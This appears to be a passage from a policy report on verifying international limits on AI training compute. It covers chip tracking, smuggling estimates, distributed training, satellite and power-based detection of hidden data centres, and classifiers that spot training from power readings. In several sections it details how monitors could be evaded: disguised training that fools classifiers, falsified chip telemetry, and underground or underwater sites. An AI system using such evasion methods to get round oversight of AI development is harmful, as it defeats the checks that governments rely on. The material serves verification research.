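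Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which monitors would follow every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. States would normally refuse any transfer to a site outside the system, and any factory that monitors could not track would have to stop production. MIRI's researchers suggest cameras in the factories and spot checks that compare the number of components at each stage, including defective ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be technically sufficient today. If it failed, governments could halt production, since only a handful of plants would have to close.

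Old stock has no such starting point. The chips have passed through server makers, dealers and cloud companies in many countries, and some owners have resold them. A monitor would have to reconstruct these sales from company records or find the chips where they are now. Scher and colleagues would give this job to intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which would combine sales records and compulsory reporting with electricity data, inspections and informants.

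China's own chip industry makes the plan for counting new chips less reliable. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by official specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It did so after the United States tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 chip and Nvidia's official exports to China paused. Huawei gets chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which makes them with older lithography machines, so a monitor who watched only TSMC and ASML's newest machines would miss them. Counting these chips requires inspectors inside Chinese factories, and therefore the Chinese government's consent.

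Inspectors could still miss chips at a factory they visited, because some chips come out defective and the share varies from month to month. A plant that made 500,000 working chips a year and falsely reported 2% of them as scrap could hide 10,000 chips a year, and an honest plant might report similar numbers in a bad month. This is why the proposed checks on the disposal of defective parts matter.

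A secret factory is less of a worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. They add that even if smaller factories became good enough, each would be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

### Smuggled chips

The best evidence that large numbers of AI chips can escape official controls comes from the illegal trade into China. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

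Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. One method adds up alleged cases of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, using indictments and press investigations. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that total.

In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through another company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, although Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the total arrived there. In the second case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's investigation, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. As with chip accounting on a larger scale,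 the gap of about 50,000 chips doesn't reveal where they went. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

To estimate a total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. It assumed about 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That gave a central estimate of 530,000. The other method started from the 70 to 100 sellers that reporters had found in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by a very wide range of annual sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

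Two earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk put it at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk built its figure on the think tank's and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for counting sellers. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a mismatch this large fits the other evidence.

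Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how a state would cheat on a treaty. Smugglers had to deceive American officials and suppliers, but selling the chips is legal in China, so their customers had little reason to hide them there. Beijing could declare them all when it joined an agreement. If it did not, American monitors would have no reliable sales records, because the paperwork shows buyers in other countries. For the same reason, Epoch AI probably counts most of these chips in its "Other" category, and on the central estimate they would make up a fifth of it.

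### Computing in other countries

A state can also use chips that never enter its territory. The estimates of smuggling and ownership exclude computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. American export rules generally permit such rentals but restrict some users and uses. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. If each chip is at least as fast as an H100, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about eight days.

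Chips rented from a cloud company are not hidden in the ordinary sense, since the company knows it has them and Epoch AI would count them as its property. But an outsider may not know who is renting them or for what. An agreement would have to specify whether a training run belongs to the country where the chips are, the country where the customer is based, or both. If the host country had not joined, its data centres might have no duty to report anything. The MIRI draft is the only one of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement, and only two others would make cloud companies check who their customers are.

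The United States is better placed than China to monitor this kind of computing. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The American government could require those companies to monitor their customers. A Chinese monitor would worry about the same sites, because they hold a great deal of American computing power that an inspection of the United States would not cover. Disputes about foreign sites have already begun. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded.

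Rented computing is one reason estimates of China's total vary. ChinaTalk added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and Western cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that result estimated how much computing China's AI services and training would need, and got 2.8 million. The match is weak confirmation because the second estimate started from a minimum need of 558,000 and assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any given time. ChinaTalk gives a range of 10% to 30% for that share. The total is 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, a gap wide enough to leave room for a large amount of hidden capacity.

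### Splitting a run across many sites

Large groups of chips are easier to find than small ones, so a violator might spread a run over many buildings. The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model have to combine their results after every step to keep the copies identical.

Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section on 10,000 H100s takes about 17 days, or about 7.5 seconds per step if the run has 200,000 steps. If the chips are split evenly among ten buildings, each building has to send a correction for every parameter after every step. That comes to 200 gigabytes at two bytes per correction, and the building has to receive about as much in return. Doing that within 7.5 seconds would require a connection of more than 200 gigabits per second. Over a one-gigabit business line, the exchange would take 27 minutes,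 and the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Dedicated fibre-optic cables between a few large sites can solve the problem. Google trained its first Gemini models across more than one data centre this way. But the sites were large, and a monitor could look for the cables as well as the buildings.

The sites could instead synchronise less often, each training its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before they combine their changes. Google DeepMind researchers published a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, in 2023. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, although the largest model they tried had only 400 million parameters. In the example above, combining changes every 500 steps would mean one exchange an hour. If the chips stopped to wait for each exchange, they would be idle about 30% of the time on the one-gigabit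 line and about 4% on a ten-gigabit line.

Some developers have openly trained models over the internet with such methods. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents, which took about 6×10^22 FLOP. Communication between sites reduced the chips' speed to about 83% of what they reached without it, or 96% when all the sites were in the United States. In 2025, the company used scattered chips for reinforcement learning on an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning is easier to split up because sites that only produce attempts need to receive new parameters occasionally but don't have to send back corrections for every parameter.

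One of the largest pre-training runs over the internet so far is Covenant-72B, which the Templar project released in early 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 5×10^23 FLOP. That is about half the limit in the MIRI draft and one two-thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP limit. Projects like this used far fewer chips than a large developer would, so their size reflects the participants' budgets as well as what the method allows.

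The lost efficiency therefore does little to protect a low limit. If 10,000 scattered chips worked at 80% of their normal speed, they would need 3.6 days instead of 2.9 to reach 10^24 FLOP. Besides leaving chips idle, scattering them may reduce how much the combined model learns from the same number of operations, because copies that train separately drift apart. The DiLoCo experiments found smaller gains from each additional copy. Nobody has published a frontier-sized run over hundreds of small sites, and it is unclear how much worse the resulting model would be.

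Memory is also a constraint, because with these methods every site usually holds a whole copy of the model. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, and the example model needs about 1.6 terabytes. A violator would have to train a smaller model, use techniques that save memory, or split each copy between sites, which would bring back much of the communication that these methods avoid.

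Splitting a run across more sites also makes a monitor more likely to find at least one of them. If each site independently has a 1% chance of coming to a monitor's attention during the project, the chance that the monitor finds at least one is about 10% with ten sites of 1,000 chips and over 99% with 625 sites of 16 chips. But the MIRI draft allows anyone to own 16 chips without declaring them, so to prove a violation, a monitor who found one of the smaller sites would have to show that it was part of a much larger run.

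### How much reassurance the numbers give

Most of the 4.5 million untraced H100-equivalents probably belong to ordinary businesses that would identify themselves if the law required it. Once monitors track new production, a violator cannot easily add to a hidden stock or replace broken chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitors would then need to search for hidden chips only when a state joins the agreement. The MIRI researcher who made the guess also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they wear out, but knows of no good estimates of how quickly that happens. If a tenth of them failed each year, a stock of 10,000 would fall to about 5,900 after five years, and the remaining chips could still pass 10^24 FLOP in five days.

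A pessimist would worry that a government that expected negotiations to succeed could put chips aside before anyone made an inventory. Negotiations could take years, and the stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and each year like that would triple the number of chips in an unexplained 5% of the stock. The smuggling cases also suggest that a chip can change hands several times before an outsider notices, even when both the manufacturer and the American government are trying to track it.

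Which of them has the better case depends largely on the limit. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP within a month, monitors would have to be sure that no violator had more than about 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents. That is 0.003% of the estimated stock in mid-2026, and no inventory of second-hand chips is likely to be that accurate. To rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year, they could miss about 80,000, or 0.25% of the stock. Today's public estimates, which rely on company accounts and press reports, are about twenty times less precise than that, but inspectors with access to sales records, factories and data centres might come close to the required precision.

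## What satellites, power records and informants can reveal

Unregistered chips still have to be kept in a building, and a government can search for that building without its rival's consent. Arms-control negotiators call the tools for this "national technical means", and Wasil and colleagues include satellite images, electricity data and informants among them. How well intelligence agencies can find a hidden data centre is mostly secret. The public evidence comes largely from researchers tracking data centres that nobody has tried very hard to hide. Their methods would probably find less against a state that was cheating, though an intelligence agency would have better equipment.

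### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public procedure for finding data centres. The researchers start with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because the site looked like one Amazon has in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

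Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling equipment around it or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, but counting the fans on the cooling units requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the operator normally needs an air quality permit, which gives their number and capacity.

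The next step is to estimate power. Since nearly all the electricity turns into heat, the cooling equipment shows roughly how much the computers can use. Epoch AI worked out from the specifications of hundreds of products how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove, and applies this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The capacity listed in a permit, in gallons of water per minute, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

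Finally, analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip uses, including its share of server and network power. They rarely know which chips are inside, so they usually infer the type from what the owner was acquiring a few months before the site opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

Omaha was an unusually good match. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100,000 H100-equivalents, that means a range of about 71,000 to 140,000, even if analysts have guessed the chip type correctly. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic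 for a building of that size.

In November 2025 the database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI estimates that the share was 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Neither figure is a detection rate, because the researchers often learn of a site only after somebody has announced it or applied for a permit.

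Coverage is also thin in China, where an American monitor would need it most. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were there, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Even American developers are often secretive about new projects. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Meta operating as "Wildcat LLC" and says that companies use such names for as long as possible. A building with an obscure owner is therefore weak evidence of a forbidden project.

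### Two sites seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists, known for tracking nuclear arsenals, has compared what companies say about their data centres with satellite images. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers a site under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

Khazna, the developer of the Ajman site, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre. A satellite image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel was still nearing completion in August. FAS concludes that the company's claim was optimistic or timed for effect, but acknowledges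 that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Two governments could similarly disagree over whether a site was "operational" when an agreement came into force.

The earliest image of Ajman, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Khazna had not yet announced the location, and an analyst could not have told from the picture that the site would become a data centre rather than, say, a factory.

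Outside observers caught xAI exceeding a numerical limit at Colossus. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. It began to remove the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The case is encouraging for monitors, but detection depended on being able to count turbines from the air, and monitors checking a limit on FLOP would have nothing comparable to count.

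Images gave a less precise estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the expected capacity was 300.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they show little about the number and type of chips or how much electricity is being used. FAS defends satellite images as a check on construction and a rough guide to capacity, but accepts much of this criticism. Analysts cannot see the chips or tell how fast the fans are turning, and they may not know whether a nearby substation serves the data centre or its neighbour. Once a site is finished, a picture may show little activity besides parked cars. The layout of the foundations can show how many rows of computers the builders plan to install, but only if a satellite passes over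 before the roof goes on.

### Why smaller sites are harder to recognise

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen, so the result doesn't establish that small sites can't be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the program found, and they acknowledge that their estimate of the smallest reliably detectable site rests on this single analysis.

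They convert 10 megawatts to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and explain the cut-off through cooling equipment. The table follows their account.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else such equipment is found | Other steady users of that much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly very large buildings | cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
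| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | large hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | small outdoor condensers | nearly half of US commercial buildings | very many mid-sized businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of large towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses too little power to justify towers, which are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

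Even the larger sites may be hard to find in practice. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and the 3% of smaller ones that have a cooling tower number more than 150,000. Few of these would have as many towers as a data centre needs, but a search program would have to tell them apart. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent buildings, somebody would still have to check about 6,000 false alarms. Clymer's result, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it, includes no false-alarm rate.

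This may explain why FAS is more pessimistic. It suggests that analysts may be unable to find even very large data centres without already knowing where to look, and it considers automated searches still mostly conceptual. Recognising a data centre in a picture of the right place is much easier than searching a country for one.

Some data centers above 10 megawatts are also exceptions. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one building can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

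Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity. The Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and Epoch AI projects that this will rise to nearly 2,300 by the third quarter of 2028. At that level, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could pass 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks. If analysts still cannot recognise sites smaller than 10 megawatts, the amount of computing that can go undetected will keep growing.

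### Electricity and heat

Most businesses use much more electricity by day than at night. A data centre's use is high and nearly constant, so a monitor with access to a utility's records could look for large, flat loads. Combining these records with satellite images helps because a data centre that looks like a warehouse may still use far more electricity than a warehouse would.

But many other sites have flat loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average mine could therefore draw 75 megawatts, as much as a data centre with about 75,000 H100-equivalents. Smelters, chip factories and chemical plants also run around the clock. There are also between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, according to one estimate, which is probably too low because it leaves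 out many in China. A government accused of hiding a training site could plausibly say it was any of these, and inspectors could not disprove that from the electricity bill.

Electricity use gives some idea of how much computing a site is doing. Wasil and colleagues suggest using the energy a data centre receives to estimate the number of FLOP it performs, though they think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts at full load. A rise of a few per cent could mean that several thousand more chips are running, or that hot weather has increased the power used for cooling.

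Utility records are also hard for a foreign government to get, because either the utility would have to cooperate or spies would have to obtain the data. A site that generates its own power doesn't appear in those records, but it needs fuel and a power plant, which may be easy to see, as the turbines at Colossus were.

Heat can reveal whether a finished building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising for concealed sites, since so much heat is hard to hide.

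Thermal satellite images have become much sharper. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the company claims that it can detect when data centres go live, but this is marketing material. FAS leaves thermal imaging of data centres to future research. A steady source of heat would have the same innocent explanations as a steady electrical load. Thermal imaging could help a monitor date when a known data centre began operating, but it would be less useful for proving that an unknown building was a data centre.

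Intercepted communications would probably add little, because the data that chips exchange during a training run stay on the site's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten think the remaining outside traffic is modest and that a careful operator could remove that clue too.

### Sites built to be hidden

The 10-megawatt figure applies to undisguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals it, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Beyond that they offer only a very rough ceiling, based on the million or so chips without a known owner, and they say their treatment of concealment is uncertain.

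Putting a data centre underground hides the building and most of its equipment. The excavation could still attract attention, and a site of this size would have to get rid of at least 10 megawatts of heat. Wasil and colleagues mention a large body of water as one place it could go. Intelligence agencies already use several methods to detect underground construction, and seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery. But the sensors have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than search for sites. Damping the vibrations might also prevent the sensors from detecting them.

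*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical underwater cluster with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts and perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods. Real underwater data centres are much smaller. Microsoft's best-known pod used 240 kilowatts and had none of the usual AI chips, and the company ended the project in 2024.

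Supplying power and removing heat on the seabed would be feasible, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Engineers often fix network faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which they can't easily do underwater. Teague and colleagues think a state could compensate with plenty of spare equipment, though this would take a lot of money and time.

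Once the pods were running, satellites would be unlikely to detect their heat except in shallow or calm water. In a lake, 150 megawatts might warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C. In open coastal water, currents would usually keep the change below the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

Sound is somewhat more promising. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local power supply, and floating microphones might pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The microphones would generally have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from its coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so proof would probably require a sonar survey of the seabed. Teague and colleagues propose that an agreement provide for such surveys, and argue that refusing one would arouse suspicion.

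The best opportunity to detect such a cluster would be during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables it would need. Satellites can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pods. This would miss a cluster that a state had installed before monitoring began, although repair ships might later reveal it.

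Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would probably prefer an underground site or an ordinary industrial building. An industrial building is the easiest kind of site to build discreetly, because deliveries and workers would look normal. It may be easier to detect after it opens, when its cooling equipment and electricity use might not fit its supposed business.

### Informants, hiring and the movements of researchers

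A person who works at a secret site can report what its chips are doing, which satellites cannot see. Baker and colleagues therefore make whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence three of their six layers of verification, and treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers would be.

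The chance that a whistleblower reveals a secret training run depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people know that a run is illegal. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, it falls to 18%. A government would pick loyal staff for a secret project and punish disclosure, and outsiders would not know which figure was closer to the truth.

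Rewards for informants have worked in other fields. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case that Wasil and colleagues cite, three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million, and the informants were awarded $83 million. But someone who exposed a secret state project would be defying their own government, without the protection those informants had, and might be unable to contact a foreign monitor at all. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person. These require the suspected state's consent, and they work only if the people involved cannot lie convincingly.

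An informant's report is also easy to dispute. The accused government can call the informant a liar, and the accuser may be unable to publish the evidence without exposing its source. Baker and colleagues note that other countries find it hard to verify such intelligence. The report would be more persuasive if the informant gave an address and satellite images then showed unexplained cooling towers there.

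Hiring can be a clue to a secret training run even without an informant. Few people have run very large training runs, and many of them are publicly known through their papers and previous employers. If several of them left for unexplained jobs or moved to the same remote town, a rival government might notice. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft treaty and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* include monitoring of researchers' employment.

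A sudden stop in scientific publication can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet bomb project. The same inference would be weaker in AI, because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. It would be weaker still if AI systems took over more of the work, so that a secret project needed fewer people.

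### The time available to find a site

A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to FAS. Some of the very largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Training can take far less time. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes three days and one of 10^26 about a month. If monitors notice a site only after it starts running, the operator could easily finish the run before they have obtained clear images and asked for an explanation.

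Monitors therefore have their best chance of detecting a site during construction, but they may not get the full two years. xAI said it set up the first 100,000 chips at Colossus in 122 days, using an existing factory building. Such a conversion might be visible from above only when the cooling and power equipment arrived. If a site was completed before the agreement, monitors would see no new construction, though archived images could help analysts reconstruct how it was built once somebody had pointed them to it.

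Finding an undeclared data centre would prove a violation only if the agreement required such sites to be declared. Otherwise the monitor would still have to establish what the computers were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. The sites in Epoch AI's database may run experiments, train models or serve customers, and Epoch AI warns that one site can do many jobs at once. Even at Omaha, where the cooling estimate was very accurate, it lists Google DeepMind's use of the site as "speculative".

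Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in the database by computing power, has an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that capacity could exceed 10^25 FLOP in under a month. The roof and fans would look the same from above whether those chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Instruments inside the building might reveal the training run, if the operator allowed them.

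## Experiments on recognising training inside a known data centre

Monitors who can install instruments in a known data centre may be able to tell whether its chips are training a model, running inference or doing something else. Researchers call this workload classification. Several small teams tried it in 2026, mostly by measuring electricity use. Power readings reveal little about an operator's models or customers, so a government might accept a power meter even if it would refuse to hand over its code.

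### Why training has a rhythm

Training updates the model's parameters at every step, whereas inference leaves them fixed. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's arithmetic units do less work and its power use briefly dips.

The rhythm is stronger in large runs because the chips have to combine their results at every step. They draw close to full power while they compute and about 30% less while they communicate. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that a cycle lasts 0.7 to 2 seconds, with 55% to 80% of it spent computing. The paper found that the rhythm changed the power draw of a single chip, which has no other chips to communicate with, by only a few watts out of about 370.

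An inference service can use just as much power, but its power use rises and falls without a regular pattern. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the servers constantly add new ones to the batch and remove finished ones.

### Readings from the chip's own sensors

The cheapest data to collect comes from the chips themselves. Nvidia's chips report their power use, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and a few other readings through standard software. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of about 160 different jobs. They used nine models of chip, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip, and up to eight chips at a time. Besides training and inference, the jobs included scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari then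 built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to separate training from everything else.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. The classifier was less reliable on unfamiliar hardware. Its accuracy stayed above 90% when it learned from one data-centre chip and was tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it learned from consumer chips and was tested on data-centre ones.

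Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. In each of five rounds, they devised ways to disguise AI training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Its average accuracy was 95.2% against disguises that were not in its training examples, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises designed by studying the classifier. It detected five of the 20 kinds of disguise less than 90% of the time, and the hardest 43% of the time.

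These results depend on accurate readings. The operator's own software collects them, so the operator could falsify them, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware prevents this, but chips with that protection don't exist yet. The method is easier to trust when a cloud company is monitoring a customer, because the customer controls neither the hardware nor the underlying system. It could help identify training on rented chips, as long as the cloud company isn't helping the customer cheat.

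### A probe on the power cable

Monitors could avoid falsified readings by using their own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables that supply one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models missing from its examples. The dip in current during the parameter update was the clearest sign of training. A slower probe may be enough, because the results barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256.

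They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training, even with no examples of that disguise in its own training data. It detected the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might be harder to catch. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

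Classifiers like this may also fail on ordinary work that was not in their training data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same model of chip. The recordings included prompt reading, the part of inference in which a model processes a user's text before answering. One version labelled all of the prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A monitor could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

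### Comparing the chip with its declared work

Kimpson tested an alternative that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record its electric current while it does that work, and a program later flags any activity that looks different. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had described this approach, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment of it with an outside sensor. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* explores a related method with power readings from a single chip.

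Kimpson's paper, dated 24 November, uses 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared activity was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among declared inference. The program raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five windows. It detected all 188, usually about three seconds after the training began.

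The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a small sample, and the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The program monitored less than half an hour of inference and raised no alarms in that time, but the true false-alarm rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour.

The method fails in two ways if the original recordings are wrong. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the program was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would notice immediately. A more dangerous failure occurred when the recordings contained some training. The program could then miss hidden training while staying quiet during declared work, so it would appear to work perfectly. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and later test the program with known training work. The recordings should also cover several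 days, because the program wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days when it relied on recordings from a single day.

An alarm from this program means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The program was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. This makes the method strict but impractical unless the operator can list everything its chips do. Kimpson used one small model with three kinds of declared work, but a commercial data centre might run hundreds of models and change them every week. The experiment also left out the disguise that had worked best against earlier classifiers.

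### One meter for a whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large job at a site with 100,000 chips. A meter on the site's main power supply would be much easier to install and guard. Kimpson and colleagues examined whether such a meter could detect training. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated the power use, basing one part of the simulation on published descriptions of training and the inference part on their own assumptions.

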